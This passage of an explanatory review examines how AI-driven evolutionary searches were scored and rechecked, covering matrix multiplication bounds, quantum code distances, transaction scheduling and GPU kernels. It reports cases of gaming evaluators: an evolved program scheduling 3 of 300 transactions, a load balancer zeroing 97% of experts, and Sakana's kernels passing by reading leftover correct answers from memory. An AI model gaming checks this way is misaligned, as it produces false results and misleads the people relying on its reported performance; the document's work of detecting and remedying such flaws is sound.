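$C$ is fixed, while $E$ and $M$ depend on a long list of probabilities that describes how to extract the products. Any permitted list proves a bound, even if no one has shown that the list is optimal. The human proof therefore reduces the problem to a search for good probabilities.

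Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, made three changes to this search. They reformulated the problem so that they could solve a larger version, with nearly 7 million parameters. They wrote a new optimisation program that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Then they let AlphaEvolve modify that program. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU, starting from the best solution its parent had found, and its fitness score was the resulting bound on $\omega$. AlphaEvolve did not contribute the theorem or the formulation, so only part of the total gain of 0.000162 is due to it.

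The optimisation used rounded decimals, so the team certified the result separately. They converted the solution to fractions, calculated with these exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the unfavourable direction. One quantity needed extra care, because it is itself a maximum: the highest entropy, a measure of spread, among all probability distributions with the same marginals, or partial totals, as a given one. An underestimate could make the bound on $\omega$ look better than it is. Dupont and colleagues prove that if a distribution $y$ with those marginals satisfies the conditions for a maximum to within an error $\varepsilon$, then

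$$H(y)\le H_{\max}\le H(y)+2\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The calculation can use the upper end of this range without knowing the exact maximum.

### Who has checked the exponent

Dupont and colleagues wrote in the August paper that they were still preparing a repository with their solution and verification code, so readers could not yet repeat the check. No outsider seems to have reported checking those numbers since.

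Others have certified slightly better bounds. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reached 2.37115924 in October, using a conventional optimiser and 212,820 parameters. Zadeh published the full list of numbers and a checker that needs only standard Python. His values are $C\approx22.4588$, $E\approx8.1061$ and $M\approx6.0530$, and anyone can confirm with a pocket calculator that they give about 2.3712. A developer known as BSD had released a certificate for 2.371169353 a day earlier.

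Zadeh's certificate supports the August claim, since an exponent below 2.37115924 is also below 2.371177, but it doesn't test the August solution. The support is only partly independent. His checker doesn't use his optimiser's code, but he wrote both, and his proof relies on the same theorem and on Dupont and colleagues' formulation of it.

That theorem comes from the paper that set the earlier record of 2.371339. Three of its six authors, Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, also co-wrote the August paper. Their involvement is good evidence that the evaluator tested the right conditions, since few people know better which lists of numbers the theorem permits. They are also unlikely to have missed a stronger earlier result, because they helped set the previous record.

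But co-authors share the credit for a result, and these three would bring the same assumptions to the new paper as to the old one. If the theorem had a gap, it could affect the earlier record, the new bound and the certification. Experts in this field make mistakes. For example, the figure of 2.3729 that Zadeh lists for Vassilevska Williams's 2012 bound comes from a corrected version of her paper. An outside reader has no stake in the result and may notice what the authors missed, as Feige did with the gadget paper.

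A different proof has since made the August bound obsolete. In October 2026 OpenAI released preprints that culminate in a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Li (2026) gives a streamlined version in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*. The main new idea is a way to combine matrix products that share variables in incompatible ways, where earlier methods had to sacrifice some of the structure. Strassen had used a simple pattern to prove a bound of 2.479, and applying the new idea to that pattern immediately gives 2.322. Li notes that a broad class of methods based on the Coppersmith–Winograd pattern can't get below 2.3078. Dupont and colleagues had expected that larger gains would need new mathematical ideas.

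The 9/4 bound implies the August bound, and its proof doesn't use that bound's 7 million parameters or the theorem behind them. It has also had far more scrutiny. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a constructive, more elementary proof, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a manuscript by Yuval Filmus with a formalization in the proof assistant Lean. Mathematicians can rework a short argument in their own terms, which they can't do with a list of 7 million numbers that only a program can check.

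In November OpenAI went further and claimed that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* says the claim has not yet been independently verified. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), OpenAI's Lean formalization covers only methods that don't use division, whereas the preprint's claim allows division.

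## Quantum codes and transaction scheduling: scores that failed a stricter check

In the complexity-theory papers, the final exact checks confirmed the searches' results. In 2026, IBM Research documented two cases in which high scores failed a stricter check. A search for quantum error-correcting codes relied on a fast estimate that made weak codes look strong. In a benchmark on scheduling database transactions, the evaluator did not check that a schedule was complete, and the top score went to a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

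### The distance of a code

An error-correcting code stores information with enough redundancy to survive some damage. The simplest one stores a bit three times, as 000 or 111. If one copy flips, the original bit can be recovered by taking the majority value. If all three flip, 000 turns into 111 and nobody can tell. A code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information unnoticed, which is 3 in this example. A code with distance 3 can correct one error, and a code with distance 12 can correct five. A code with distance 2 can detect a single error but can't correct it.

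A quantum code spreads $k$ qubits of information over $n$ physical qubits. Repeated checks each cover a few qubits and detect when an odd number of them have flipped. A second set of checks does the same for phase errors, which ordinary bits don't have. The parameters $(n, k, d)$ describe such a code, where $d$ is the distance.

In a bivariate bicycle code, two polynomials $A$ and $B$ in the variables $x$ and $y$ determine which qubits each check covers. A leading example is the "gross code", with $(n, k, d) = (144, 12, 12)$. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that propose such polynomials. Over five campaigns, they screened about 200,000 codes and spent around $400 on language models. They compared codes by $kd^2/n$, which is 12 for the gross code.

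### An estimate that can only be too high

A short calculation gives $k$ exactly, but the distance is hard to find. The exact method took about ten minutes per code, so in the first three campaigns the evaluator used a much faster estimate based on BP-OSD, a decoder that normally works out which errors have occurred. Each trial picked a random type of error that the checks would miss and looked for a small example of it. The size of the smallest example found across all trials was the estimate.

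An unnoticed error on 14 qubits proves that the distance is at most 14. There could still be an unnoticed error on fewer qubits, even just 2, so the estimate is either right or too high.

Codes with $A = B$ show how far off the decoder's distance estimate can be. In these codes the qubits form pairs, and every check covers either both members of a pair or neither. A check detects only an odd number of flips, so an error that flips both members goes undetected. Cruz-Benito and colleagues prove that every such code that stores information has distance exactly 2. One of them, with $n = 144$ and $k = 32$, has 72 of these pairs, yet the decoder estimated its distance as 14 after 150,000 trials.

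The errors weren't spread evenly. For the gross code, all 30 batches of trials gave the correct distance of 12. The large overestimates came from codes with a high $k$, which the search was already favouring, and squaring the distance magnified them. A code with $n = 360$ and $k = 40$ had an estimated distance of 24, which gives

$$\frac{40 \times 24^2}{360} = 64$$

or more than five times the gross code's value. Its true distance is 2, and the true value is 0.44.

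As a safeguard, the evaluator discounted codes whose estimated distance was suspiciously large compared with $\sqrt{n}$, but it applied no discount to ratios up to 1.3. This code's ratio was 1.26, so it passed. The safeguard couldn't reliably catch errors in the distance estimate because it relied on that same estimate.

Cruz-Benito and colleagues say that the inflated distances made the fitness signal unreliable for high-$k$ codes, and that the search was in effect optimising $k$ alone. The third campaign stopped improving about halfway through, which they attribute to this lopsided objective rather than to a lack of better codes. For comparison, they ran a conventional genetic algorithm that optimised only $k$. It reached the largest possible $k$, half the number of physical qubits, at every grid size tested, but only with codes of distance 2 or less.

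### The exact distances

The exact method turns the question into an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let $x_j$ be 1 if an error hits qubit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The program looks for

$$\min \sum_j x_j \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{j\in S} x_j = 2u_S \ \text{ for every check } S, \qquad \sum_{j\in L} x_j = 2v+1$$

where $u_S$ and $v$ can be any whole numbers. The first condition keeps every check silent, because each covers an even number of affected qubits. In the second, $L$ is a set of qubits chosen so that hitting an odd number of them changes the stored information. A standard bicycle code needs $2k$ such sets to cover every possible change, and its distance is the smallest of the $2k$ answers.

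For example, the checks in the three-copy code compare the first bit with the second and the second with the third, and $L$ is the first bit. The condition on $L$ forces $x_1 = 1$. The first check then forces $x_2 = 1$ and the second forces $x_3 = 1$, so the minimum is 3.

For larger codes, a solver repeatedly splits the possible errors into groups and discards any group that can't contain a smaller error than the smallest found so far. The distance is exact if the solver finishes, but if it runs out of time, the smallest error it has found only gives an upper limit on the distance. Cruz-Benito and colleagues first tested the method on the gross code and another code of known distance, and it was right for both.

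The table shows results for some of the codes. Its estimates come from longer runs after the search, so they are better than those used during the search.

| $n$ | $k$ | Fast estimate of distance | Integer programming | $kd^2/n$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 |
| 288 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 |
| 288 | 50 | 34 | 8 | 11.1 |
| 360 | 20 | 14 | at most 14 | at most 10.9 |
| 288 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 12.0 |
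| 144 | 54 | 24 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 144 | 32 | 14 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 360 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about some of the estimates. For the last code, it attributes the estimate of 24 to a run of 150,000 trials in the text and to a run ten times longer in a footnote. This inconsistency doesn't affect the exact distances.

Of the remaining codes, (288, 16, 12) is probably the most useful. Its checks connect qubits that are relatively close together. In a simulation where each qubit had a 5% chance of flipping, it lost information in 4.18% of trials, compared with 3.70% for the gross code, which stores four fewer qubits.

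The code with $k = 24$ still had a good distance of 12 but failed a different test. Its polynomials contain only even powers of $x$, so its checks split into two groups that share no qubits, which makes it two separate gross codes. An exact distance calculation can't reveal this. Cruz-Benito and colleagues found it by examining which qubits the checks connect.

The team also searched for codes whose checks detect both kinds of error at once. One of these has the same parameters as the gross code, (144, 12, 12), and its distance is exact, but some of its checks cover eight qubits instead of six. Of the 368 codes of this type in the catalogue, 117 have only an upper limit on their distance. Some of those limits are very high, such as 40 for a code with $n = 360$ and $k = 10$, which would give a value of 44.4. They deserve little weight, because when the team used more computing time on 149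 codes of this type, 33 of the distance estimates fell, one from 24 to 16.

The paper lists 465 distinct codes in total. None of the standard ones has a higher $kd^2/n$ than the best earlier code of the same length. With 288 qubits, for example, the best earlier code is (288, 12, 18), for which $kd^2/n$ is 13.5. The team did all the checks itself, and although the code and data are public, no outsider seems to have published a recheck. The warning about the estimate has outside support. Cruz-Benito and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which the same decoder missed the correct distance of a code with only 48 qubits.

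### Three transactions out of 300

A database transaction reads and writes several records. Transactions that need the same record may have to wait for one another, so their order affects the total time they take, or makespan. In *Towards Optimal Transaction Scheduling*, Cheng, Kabcenell and colleagues (2024) proposed a greedy rule, SMF, for choosing the order. Their database system using SMF processed up to 3.9 times as many transactions per second.

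Scheduling later became one of the tasks in the ADRS benchmark. The abbreviation stands for AI-driven research for systems, an approach that *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) presented with case studies on databases, cloud networks and the running of language models. The scheduling evaluator gives a program the score

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1+\text{makespan}}$$

so a schedule with a makespan of 227 scores 4,386.

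Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, used this task in a September study of how to divide a search budget. They compared OpenEvolve with two newer systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which adjust their search strategy as they go. Each system had 40 runs of 200 rounds with the same language model. The evaluator tested programs on three workloads of 100 transactions each. These were the best programs:

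| System | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99. The evaluator accepted it because the validity check tested only whether the schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained. In effect, it looked for duplicates. In simplified Python, the difference between that check and a sufficient one is small:

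```
len(set(schedule)) == len(schedule)      # no duplicates
sorted(schedule) == list(range(100))     # every transaction, once
```

OpenEvolve's program beat EvoX's by 13%, but it completed only two of the three workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. A 13% gain is believable, so this failure is more worrying in practice than a score four times higher than any earlier result, which invites suspicion.

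Requiring full coverage disqualifies the top two programs and moves EvoX from last place to first. That comparison is a little unfair, since the other two systems also produced complete schedules that ranked lower in their own runs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reran the stored programs in October and credited each run with its best complete schedule. They divided the results by those of programs that the model had written independently, without evolution. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04, leaving it narrowly first.

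The flaw also affects the averages. AdaEvolve's expected score from a single run was 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs scheduled just one transaction per workload. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

### Has anyone repaired the benchmark?

Oved and colleagues wrote in September that the benchmark lacked a coverage check. They don't mention a repair in either of their papers, and the benchmark's maintainers don't appear to have announced one since.

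It is also unclear whether the flaw inflated earlier published scores. Oved and colleagues say previous studies, like theirs, kept whatever the evaluator accepted. *Barbarians at the Gate* reported a makespan 34% below SMF's when the program could see all the transactions in advance, and a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), raised the figure to 60%. Nobody seems to have published a count of the transactions behind either figure, although readers can inspect code from the evolved policy in the first paper.

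The earlier scores may still be valid. Most earlier studies ran each system once, and a few ran it up to three times. At the rate that Oved and colleagues observed, three AdaEvolve runs would have had about a 15% chance of finding the one-transaction trick. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports scores of 3,921.6 and 3,937.0 for the same task. By the formula, these correspond to makespans of 254 and 253, longer than EvoX's complete schedule. This suggests that no transactions were missing, though a poor schedule could also be incomplete.

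The benchmark's creators knew this could happen. *Barbarians at the Gate* lists exploiting the evaluator among common failures. The follow-up describes a program for distributing the parts of a language model, called experts, across processors. The program balanced the load by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The follow-up recommends stronger evaluators and letting the model make only small edits, because complete rewrites led to more frequent and subtler exploits.

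### Matching the remedy to the fault

The distance estimate for the bicycle codes measured the right quantity inaccurately. More trials or a better decoder could improve it, and a second method of measuring distance was needed to check it. Measuring the makespan of 46 again would not reveal a problem, because the number was accurate but the evaluator had accepted a schedule it should have rejected. The evaluator needed to check one more condition before accepting a schedule.

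Running the exact method on every code would have been too slow, so in the last two campaigns Cruz-Benito and colleagues applied it during the search to only the most promising candidates. This limits how long the search can build on a code whose score was overestimated, but it does little for a good code that never ranks near the top because the estimate is too high for other codes.

A missing condition is easy to add once somebody notices it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar flaw in a search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model keeps in its limited working memory. Two evolved rules kept everything, and the evaluator never checked the amount against the limit. The researchers added that check, corrected both programs and reran the tests. For the ADRS tasks, Oved and colleagues suggest storing a coverage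 figure with every candidate, so that nobody has to rerun old programs to find out what they left undone.

Coverage isn't always enough. In Cloudcast, another ADRS task, a program plans how to copy data between cloud regions at low cost. The evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program itself submitted, so a plan could deliver all the data and still be scored at a falsely low cost. Rerunning the plan gave the same false cost. Oved and colleagues found the error only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

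Another approach is to look for inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the one it replaced. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, automated this search and applied it to 30 evolved programs for five systems tasks, including transaction scheduling. They found 49 weaknesses. In 25 cases the evolved program became much slower, and in seven it crashed or returned an invalid result where the original had worked. One evolved policy for placing language models on GPUs grew from 45 lines to 456. When the team penalised such weaknesses during the search, the final programs avoided them, but the claimed gains shrank, and some programs did little better than the human-written one.

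*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader procedure. Before the search, the researchers write down which inputs it may access, what criteria a result must meet and what they could claim from it. Afterwards, the system freezes the chosen artefact and replays it in a clean process, and the outcome can't influence the selection. Each check can return pass, fail or unresolved, and only a pass counts. The bicycle codes for which only an upper limit on the distance is known would remain unresolved.

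The evidence for EPOCH comes from its own developers. They tested it on 12 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs to speed up, with three runs per task. During the search, EPOCH scored 0.65 and the strongest competitor, AdaEvolve, scored 0.53. The developers then replayed frozen programs for seven tasks on 32 unused inputs each. EPOCH still led all four competitors on average, but by only 0.04 to 0.11, and on one task it was 0.27 behind. The two sets of figures cover different programs, so overfitting may not fully explain the smaller lead. The largest gain on a single task was 0.48, which adds about 0.07 to a seven-task average, so the lead may depend heavily on that task.

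Guo and colleagues also removed four of EPOCH's components in turn, and its average score on six other tasks fell each time. These averages exaggerate small differences, because the worst version on each task counts as 0 and the best as 100. On one task, the accuracies were 0.71 for the full system and 0.70 for every other version. They didn't remove replay, so the experiment doesn't show how many false results replay would catch.

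Replay alone would not have caught the problem in either of IBM's cases. The same evaluator would have given the three-transaction program 21,277 points again, and the same decoder would probably have missed the same small errors. Guo and colleagues recognise this limit and recommend rebuilding the test independently from the definition of the task. They also deliberately damage a valid result and confirm that the checker rejects it. In the scheduling task, submitting a complete schedule with one transaction removed would have shown that the evaluator accepted incomplete schedules.

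## Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer and its corrected speedups

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced an evolutionary search that it said produced GPU kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones. Within about a day, outside users had failed to reproduce the figures, and the company admitted that some kernels had bypassed the evaluator's correctness check. In the company's later work, the largest speedup over the best standard alternative is 3.4x on the type of GPU used for the search.

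### The announcement

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, includes GPU kernels for common operations such as matrix products. A faster kernel saves time wherever a network uses that operation. Specialists write such kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this work. A language model translates a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel, which becomes the starting program for an evolutionary search. Four language models then propose 40 new kernels over ten generations. Their prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the evaluator, ordered from slowest to fastest.

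The researchers ran the system on KernelBench, a collection of 250 operations and networks that has its own weaknesses. PyTorch provided both the reference output and the baseline running time.

Some of the gains were modest and plausible. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network, the speedup rose from 1.04x after translation to 1.44x after evolution, largely because the evolved kernel combined two steps and so moved less data through memory. The advertised figures were much larger. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes the claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x". The project page by Lange, Prasad and colleagues lists 381x for instance normalisation, which rescales the numbers in an image, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are zero.

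### An answer left in memory

A kernel needs a block of GPU memory for its output. PyTorch reuses released blocks because that is faster than requesting new ones. Reserving a block doesn't erase it, so it may still hold numbers from an earlier calculation. If the evaluator has just run the reference implementation, those numbers can be the correct answer.

This simplified evaluator, which is not Sakana's code, has the fault:

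```
expected = reference(x).clone()       # keep a copy, release the original
output = torch.empty_like(expected)   # may receive the released block
candidate(x, output)                  # writes nothing
assert torch.allclose(output, expected)
```

Suppose the reference doubles every number and `x` is (1, 2, 3). The reference writes (2, 4, 6) into a block of memory, the evaluator copies the result, and PyTorch releases the block. PyTorch then assigns the same block, which still contains (2, 4, 6), to the candidate's output, so a candidate that does nothing passes.

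The match is exact, so a stricter tolerance wouldn't catch it. More careful timing wouldn't either, because the kernel really does finish quickly. Since it looks faster than any legitimate kernel, the search then shows it to the language models as the best example so far.

One remedy is to fill the output block with an impossible value before the candidate runs, so a kernel that writes nothing fails. Another is to run the candidate before the reference, so the correct answer isn't in memory yet.

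### How outsiders found it

Sakana published about 30,000 kernels with their claimed speedups. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could compile one, time it with ordinary code and compare its output with PyTorch's, without repeating the search. The company credits the X user @main_horse with discovering that the system had found a way to cheat.

*Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch story republished on the Kowatek blog, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown with one of the kernels. Sakana had listed that kernel as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, so it was probably the one for lower triangular matrices. The claimed and measured speeds differ by a factor of about 450. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's code contained a subtle error. He also pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very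 different results, which should have alerted the company.

Readers could have become suspicious of the 147 without running anything. For two lower triangular matrices with $n$ rows, skipping the zeros reduces the textbook method's $n^3$ multiplications to

$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

For $n=2$ that is 4 multiplications instead of 8, and for large matrices it is about a sixth of $n^3$. Skipping zeros can therefore give a speedup of at most about 6. To reach 147, the kernel would also have to do the remaining multiplications more than 24 times as fast as PyTorch. Yet Lange, Prasad and colleagues themselves found matrix multiplication hard to speed up, because PyTorch already uses highly optimised code for it.

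A similar argument applies to instance normalisation. It needs little arithmetic, so the kernel spends most of its time reading and writing memory. Even a perfect kernel must read every input and write every output once. A 381-fold speedup would mean PyTorch's version spent almost all of its time on unnecessary work.

### The apology and the amended paper

Sakana responded on X on 21 February (22 February in Japan). In the statement, preserved on the Scrapbox wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company said that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and acknowledged that it had found other exploits. According to the statement as reproduced in the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana had made its evaluation and timing code more robust, was revising the paper and results, and deeply apologised to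 its readers.

The company's chief executive, David Ha, later gave a much lower estimate. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia story, quotes him as saying that preliminary results were closer to "the 10% to 100% level". If he meant that the kernels were 10% to 100% faster, the speedups were 1.1 to 2 times, rather than the 10 to 100 times Sakana had announced.

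Sakana also amended the paper to thank @main_horse and describe the memory fault, but kept the date of 20 February. The new version says the fault affected "a small percentage of cases", without giving a number. The archive contains 17,481 kernels marked as correct, so even 1% would be about 175.

The table compares figures from the project page with those in the amended paper. Both sets cover the same tasks and use ordinary PyTorch as the baseline.

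| Result | Project page | Amended paper |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | 381 | 4.13 |
| Lower triangular matrices | 147 | about 4.5 |
| Median over all 250 tasks | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Median over the 186 tasks with no slowdown | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The new figure for triangular matrices is below the limit of 6 from skipping zeros. The medians match, but they could still be wrong. A median hardly moves when a few extreme results fall, and false results of ordinary size could still have inflated it. The median of 1.34 summarizes the system better than the 1.52, which leaves out the 64 tasks on which the system failed to match PyTorch.

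The project page still showed the two disproved speedups in November 2025 and called the archive "verified". Sakana doesn't appear to have published a list of the false kernels, so anyone who uses the archive has to look for them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes such a search for 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked as correct. If it cheated or merely called PyTorch's own routines, they rejected it and reviewed the next. They used Sakana's published speedups and didn't run the kernels themselves, so their review didn't confirm the speed of the kernels they kept.

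### A stricter benchmark

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) presented a new benchmark, robust-kbench, and a revised version of the search. By August 2026, Sakana AI's web page for the AI CUDA Engineer contained only this paper's title, its abstract and a link to it.

KernelBench tests each kernel on inputs of a single shape, while robust-kbench varies the shapes, the random inputs and the method of setting the network's initial weights. In one task, a kernel passes only if it works for batches of both 64 and 4 inputs, and for layers with both 10 and 4,096 outputs. The benchmark also covers the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust a network's weights, whereas the original search dealt only with the forward pass.

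To measure speed, the researchers run each kernel 25 times as a warm-up and then average 2,000 timed runs. Sakana had also averaged 2,000 runs when timing the original archive. The new benchmark adds several independent timing methods, which broadly agreed when tested on the researchers' finished kernels, though the size of the speedups varied.

The revised search also includes three language-model verifiers, which look for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results before a kernel reaches the GPU. The researchers tuned each verifier on a balanced set of 30 kernels and report accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73%, where guessing would score 50%. They say the verifiers also did well on about 20 kernels not used in the tuning. In forward passes, the verifiers raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. Filtering kernels this way saves computing time, but approval from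 a verifier that misjudges a quarter of kernels is weak evidence that a kernel is correct, so researchers still have to run it and compare its output with the reference.

### Correct kernels with misleading speedups

Lange, Sun and colleagues also ran the revised search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the 88 tasks they considered compromised. If both averages are arithmetic means over every included task, the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2x.

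In two of their examples, unlike the memory fault, the kernels produce correct output. In one, the task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only scales each row. The benchmark's PyTorch code builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and performs a full matrix multiplication. With 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 4,096 times as many multiplications as necessary. The evolved kernel just scales the rows and runs 51 times as fast, but changing one line of the PyTorch code would also avoid the waste.

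The other example includes a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The task applies it to a list containing only one number, for which the result is always

$$\frac{e^x}{e^x}=1$$

The steps before the softmax therefore can't affect the output, and the steps after it only turn the 1 into another constant. The kernel just writes that constant everywhere, which gives it a speedup of 124. Its output is correct for every input, so no stricter comparison with the reference would reject it. The fault is in the task, though Lange, Sun and colleagues call such speedups fake.

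This second group of problems also undermines the amended version of the original paper, which still claims speedups of at least 50 for diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions. Of the eight kernels the paper highlights from the first two levels of KernelBench, six are for tasks later listed as compromised, including all four with speedups above 10. The list is itself open to dispute. Most of its tasks are there because their baselines were judged inefficient, and the researchers relied on a language model for that judgment, so a different judge would change the average of 1.49.

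A few extreme results can dominate an average. A single speedup of 124 adds 0.62 to an average over 200 tasks. *CUDA-L1* (2025), whose system uses reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search, reports an average speedup of 3.12 across all 250 KernelBench tasks but a median of 1.42. Its largest speedup, 120, contributes 0.48 to the average.

### The speedups that remained

Lange, Sun and colleagues report results for 12 kernels on robust-kbench, comparing each with ordinary PyTorch and with PyTorch's own compiler, which optimises a program before running it. The table shows eight of the results on an Nvidia H100, the GPU used for the search. The last column gives the speedup over the faster baseline for each kernel.

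| Operation | Over ordinary PyTorch | Over compiled PyTorch | Over the faster baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 | 0.91 |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 | 3.40 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.49 |
| RMS normalisation from Llama | 3.93 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Feed-forward block from Llama | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
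| Linear layer, backward pass | 1.19 | 1.84 | 1.19 |
| Max pooling, backward pass | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The first two results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The evolved layer-normalisation kernel is 12.5 times faster than ordinary PyTorch, but compiled PyTorch is more than five times faster than the kernel. For cross-entropy loss, compiling makes PyTorch about 27 times slower, and the kernel's speedup of 24.87 is measured against that slower compiled version.

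On the H100, eight of the 12 kernels beat the faster baseline, one matches it and three are slower. The median speedup is about 1.2x and the largest is 3.40x. These gains are small compared with the original claim, but a 2.5x speedup of a ResNet block would still be useful if it held up elsewhere.

It shrinks to 1.34 on an RTX 4090 and 1.40 on an A6000, two other Nvidia GPUs. The convolution kernel's speedup over the faster baseline rises to 4.39 and 4.28 on the same GPUs. The kernel for the backward pass of max pooling is slower than ordinary PyTorch on both GPUs. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage on input shapes that the search had not used, but the kernels for layer normalisation and for a linear layer followed by ReLU performed worse on them.

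None of these results can be used as a corrected version of the February figures, because the revised search used newer language models and generated twice as many proposals per generation, and most of the robust-kbench tasks differ from those in KernelBench. For example, the original paper's speedup of 1.44 was for a complete ResNet18 network, whereas the later 2.49 is for one block of a ResNet. The 3.13 and 1.49 figures are directly comparable, but the drop between them shows the effect of excluding tasks from the new results and is unrelated to the memory fault.

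## KernelBench speedups measured again

Sakana AI's search took its 250 tasks from KernelBench, and many later kernel searches use the same collection. Since 2025, other researchers have found KernelBench's correctness tests and timing baseline too lenient. In July 2026, a recheck with stricter versions of both lowered the best model's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. But part of that drop comes from a debatable choice of baseline, and the recheck didn't involve evolutionary search.

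### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Each task in *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) consists of a PyTorch program and code that generates inputs of a fixed shape. The language model has to write a faster program that gives the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix product or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could merge into one kernel, and level 3 has 50 complete networks.

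The evaluator compares the outputs of the two programs on five random inputs. To justify so few, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, and the rest failed to run or produced output of the wrong shape. More random inputs of the same kind would therefore add little, but the researchers didn't test other kinds.

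For timing, the evaluator runs each program three times as a warm-up and averages the next 100 runs. The benchmark's main measure is the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and its speedup $s_i$ exceeds a threshold $p$:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and } s_i > p\,\}$$

If a model solves four tasks correctly with speedups of 2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4, its $\text{fast}_0$ is 100%, its $\text{fast}_1$ is 50% and its $\text{fast}_{1.5}$ is 25%. In February 2025 the best $\text{fast}_1$ on level 2 was 36%, and no model exceeded 12% on the other two levels.

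An evolutionary search usually works on one task at a time and needs a score to maximize, so it uses the speedup. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a fitness score proportional to the speedup, with low scores for programs that fail to compile or fail the correctness test. The system in *KernelFoundry* (2026) compiles, tests and times each candidate, and uses fitness to help choose which kernels to show the language model next.

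A kernel that skips work but still passes the correctness tests often gets the top score, so wrong kernels are probably more common among a search's winners than among passing kernels in general.

### Wrong kernels that pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimated how often this happens. They took three generated kernels for each level 1 task, asked the language model o3-mini to find flaws and write tests to expose them, and checked those tests by hand. They then ran the tests on the kernels Sakana AI had published. The share of kernels found correct was about 31 percentage points lower than under KernelBench's own tests.

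Those kernels came from an evolutionary search. The estimate depends on what counts as a correct kernel. Zhu and colleagues fault KernelBench for never varying the shape of the inputs or their layout in memory, but a KernelBench task only requires a kernel to handle one shape, and writing a kernel for a single known shape is a normal optimisation. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many of the failures came from new shapes and how many from wrong answers on the original one.

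Their printed example, a layer-normalisation kernel, is also doubtful. They say it reads uninitialised memory when it has more threads than numbers to process, but in the printed code every thread stores a value before any other thread reads it. The error would have to come from the code that launches the kernel, which they don't print.

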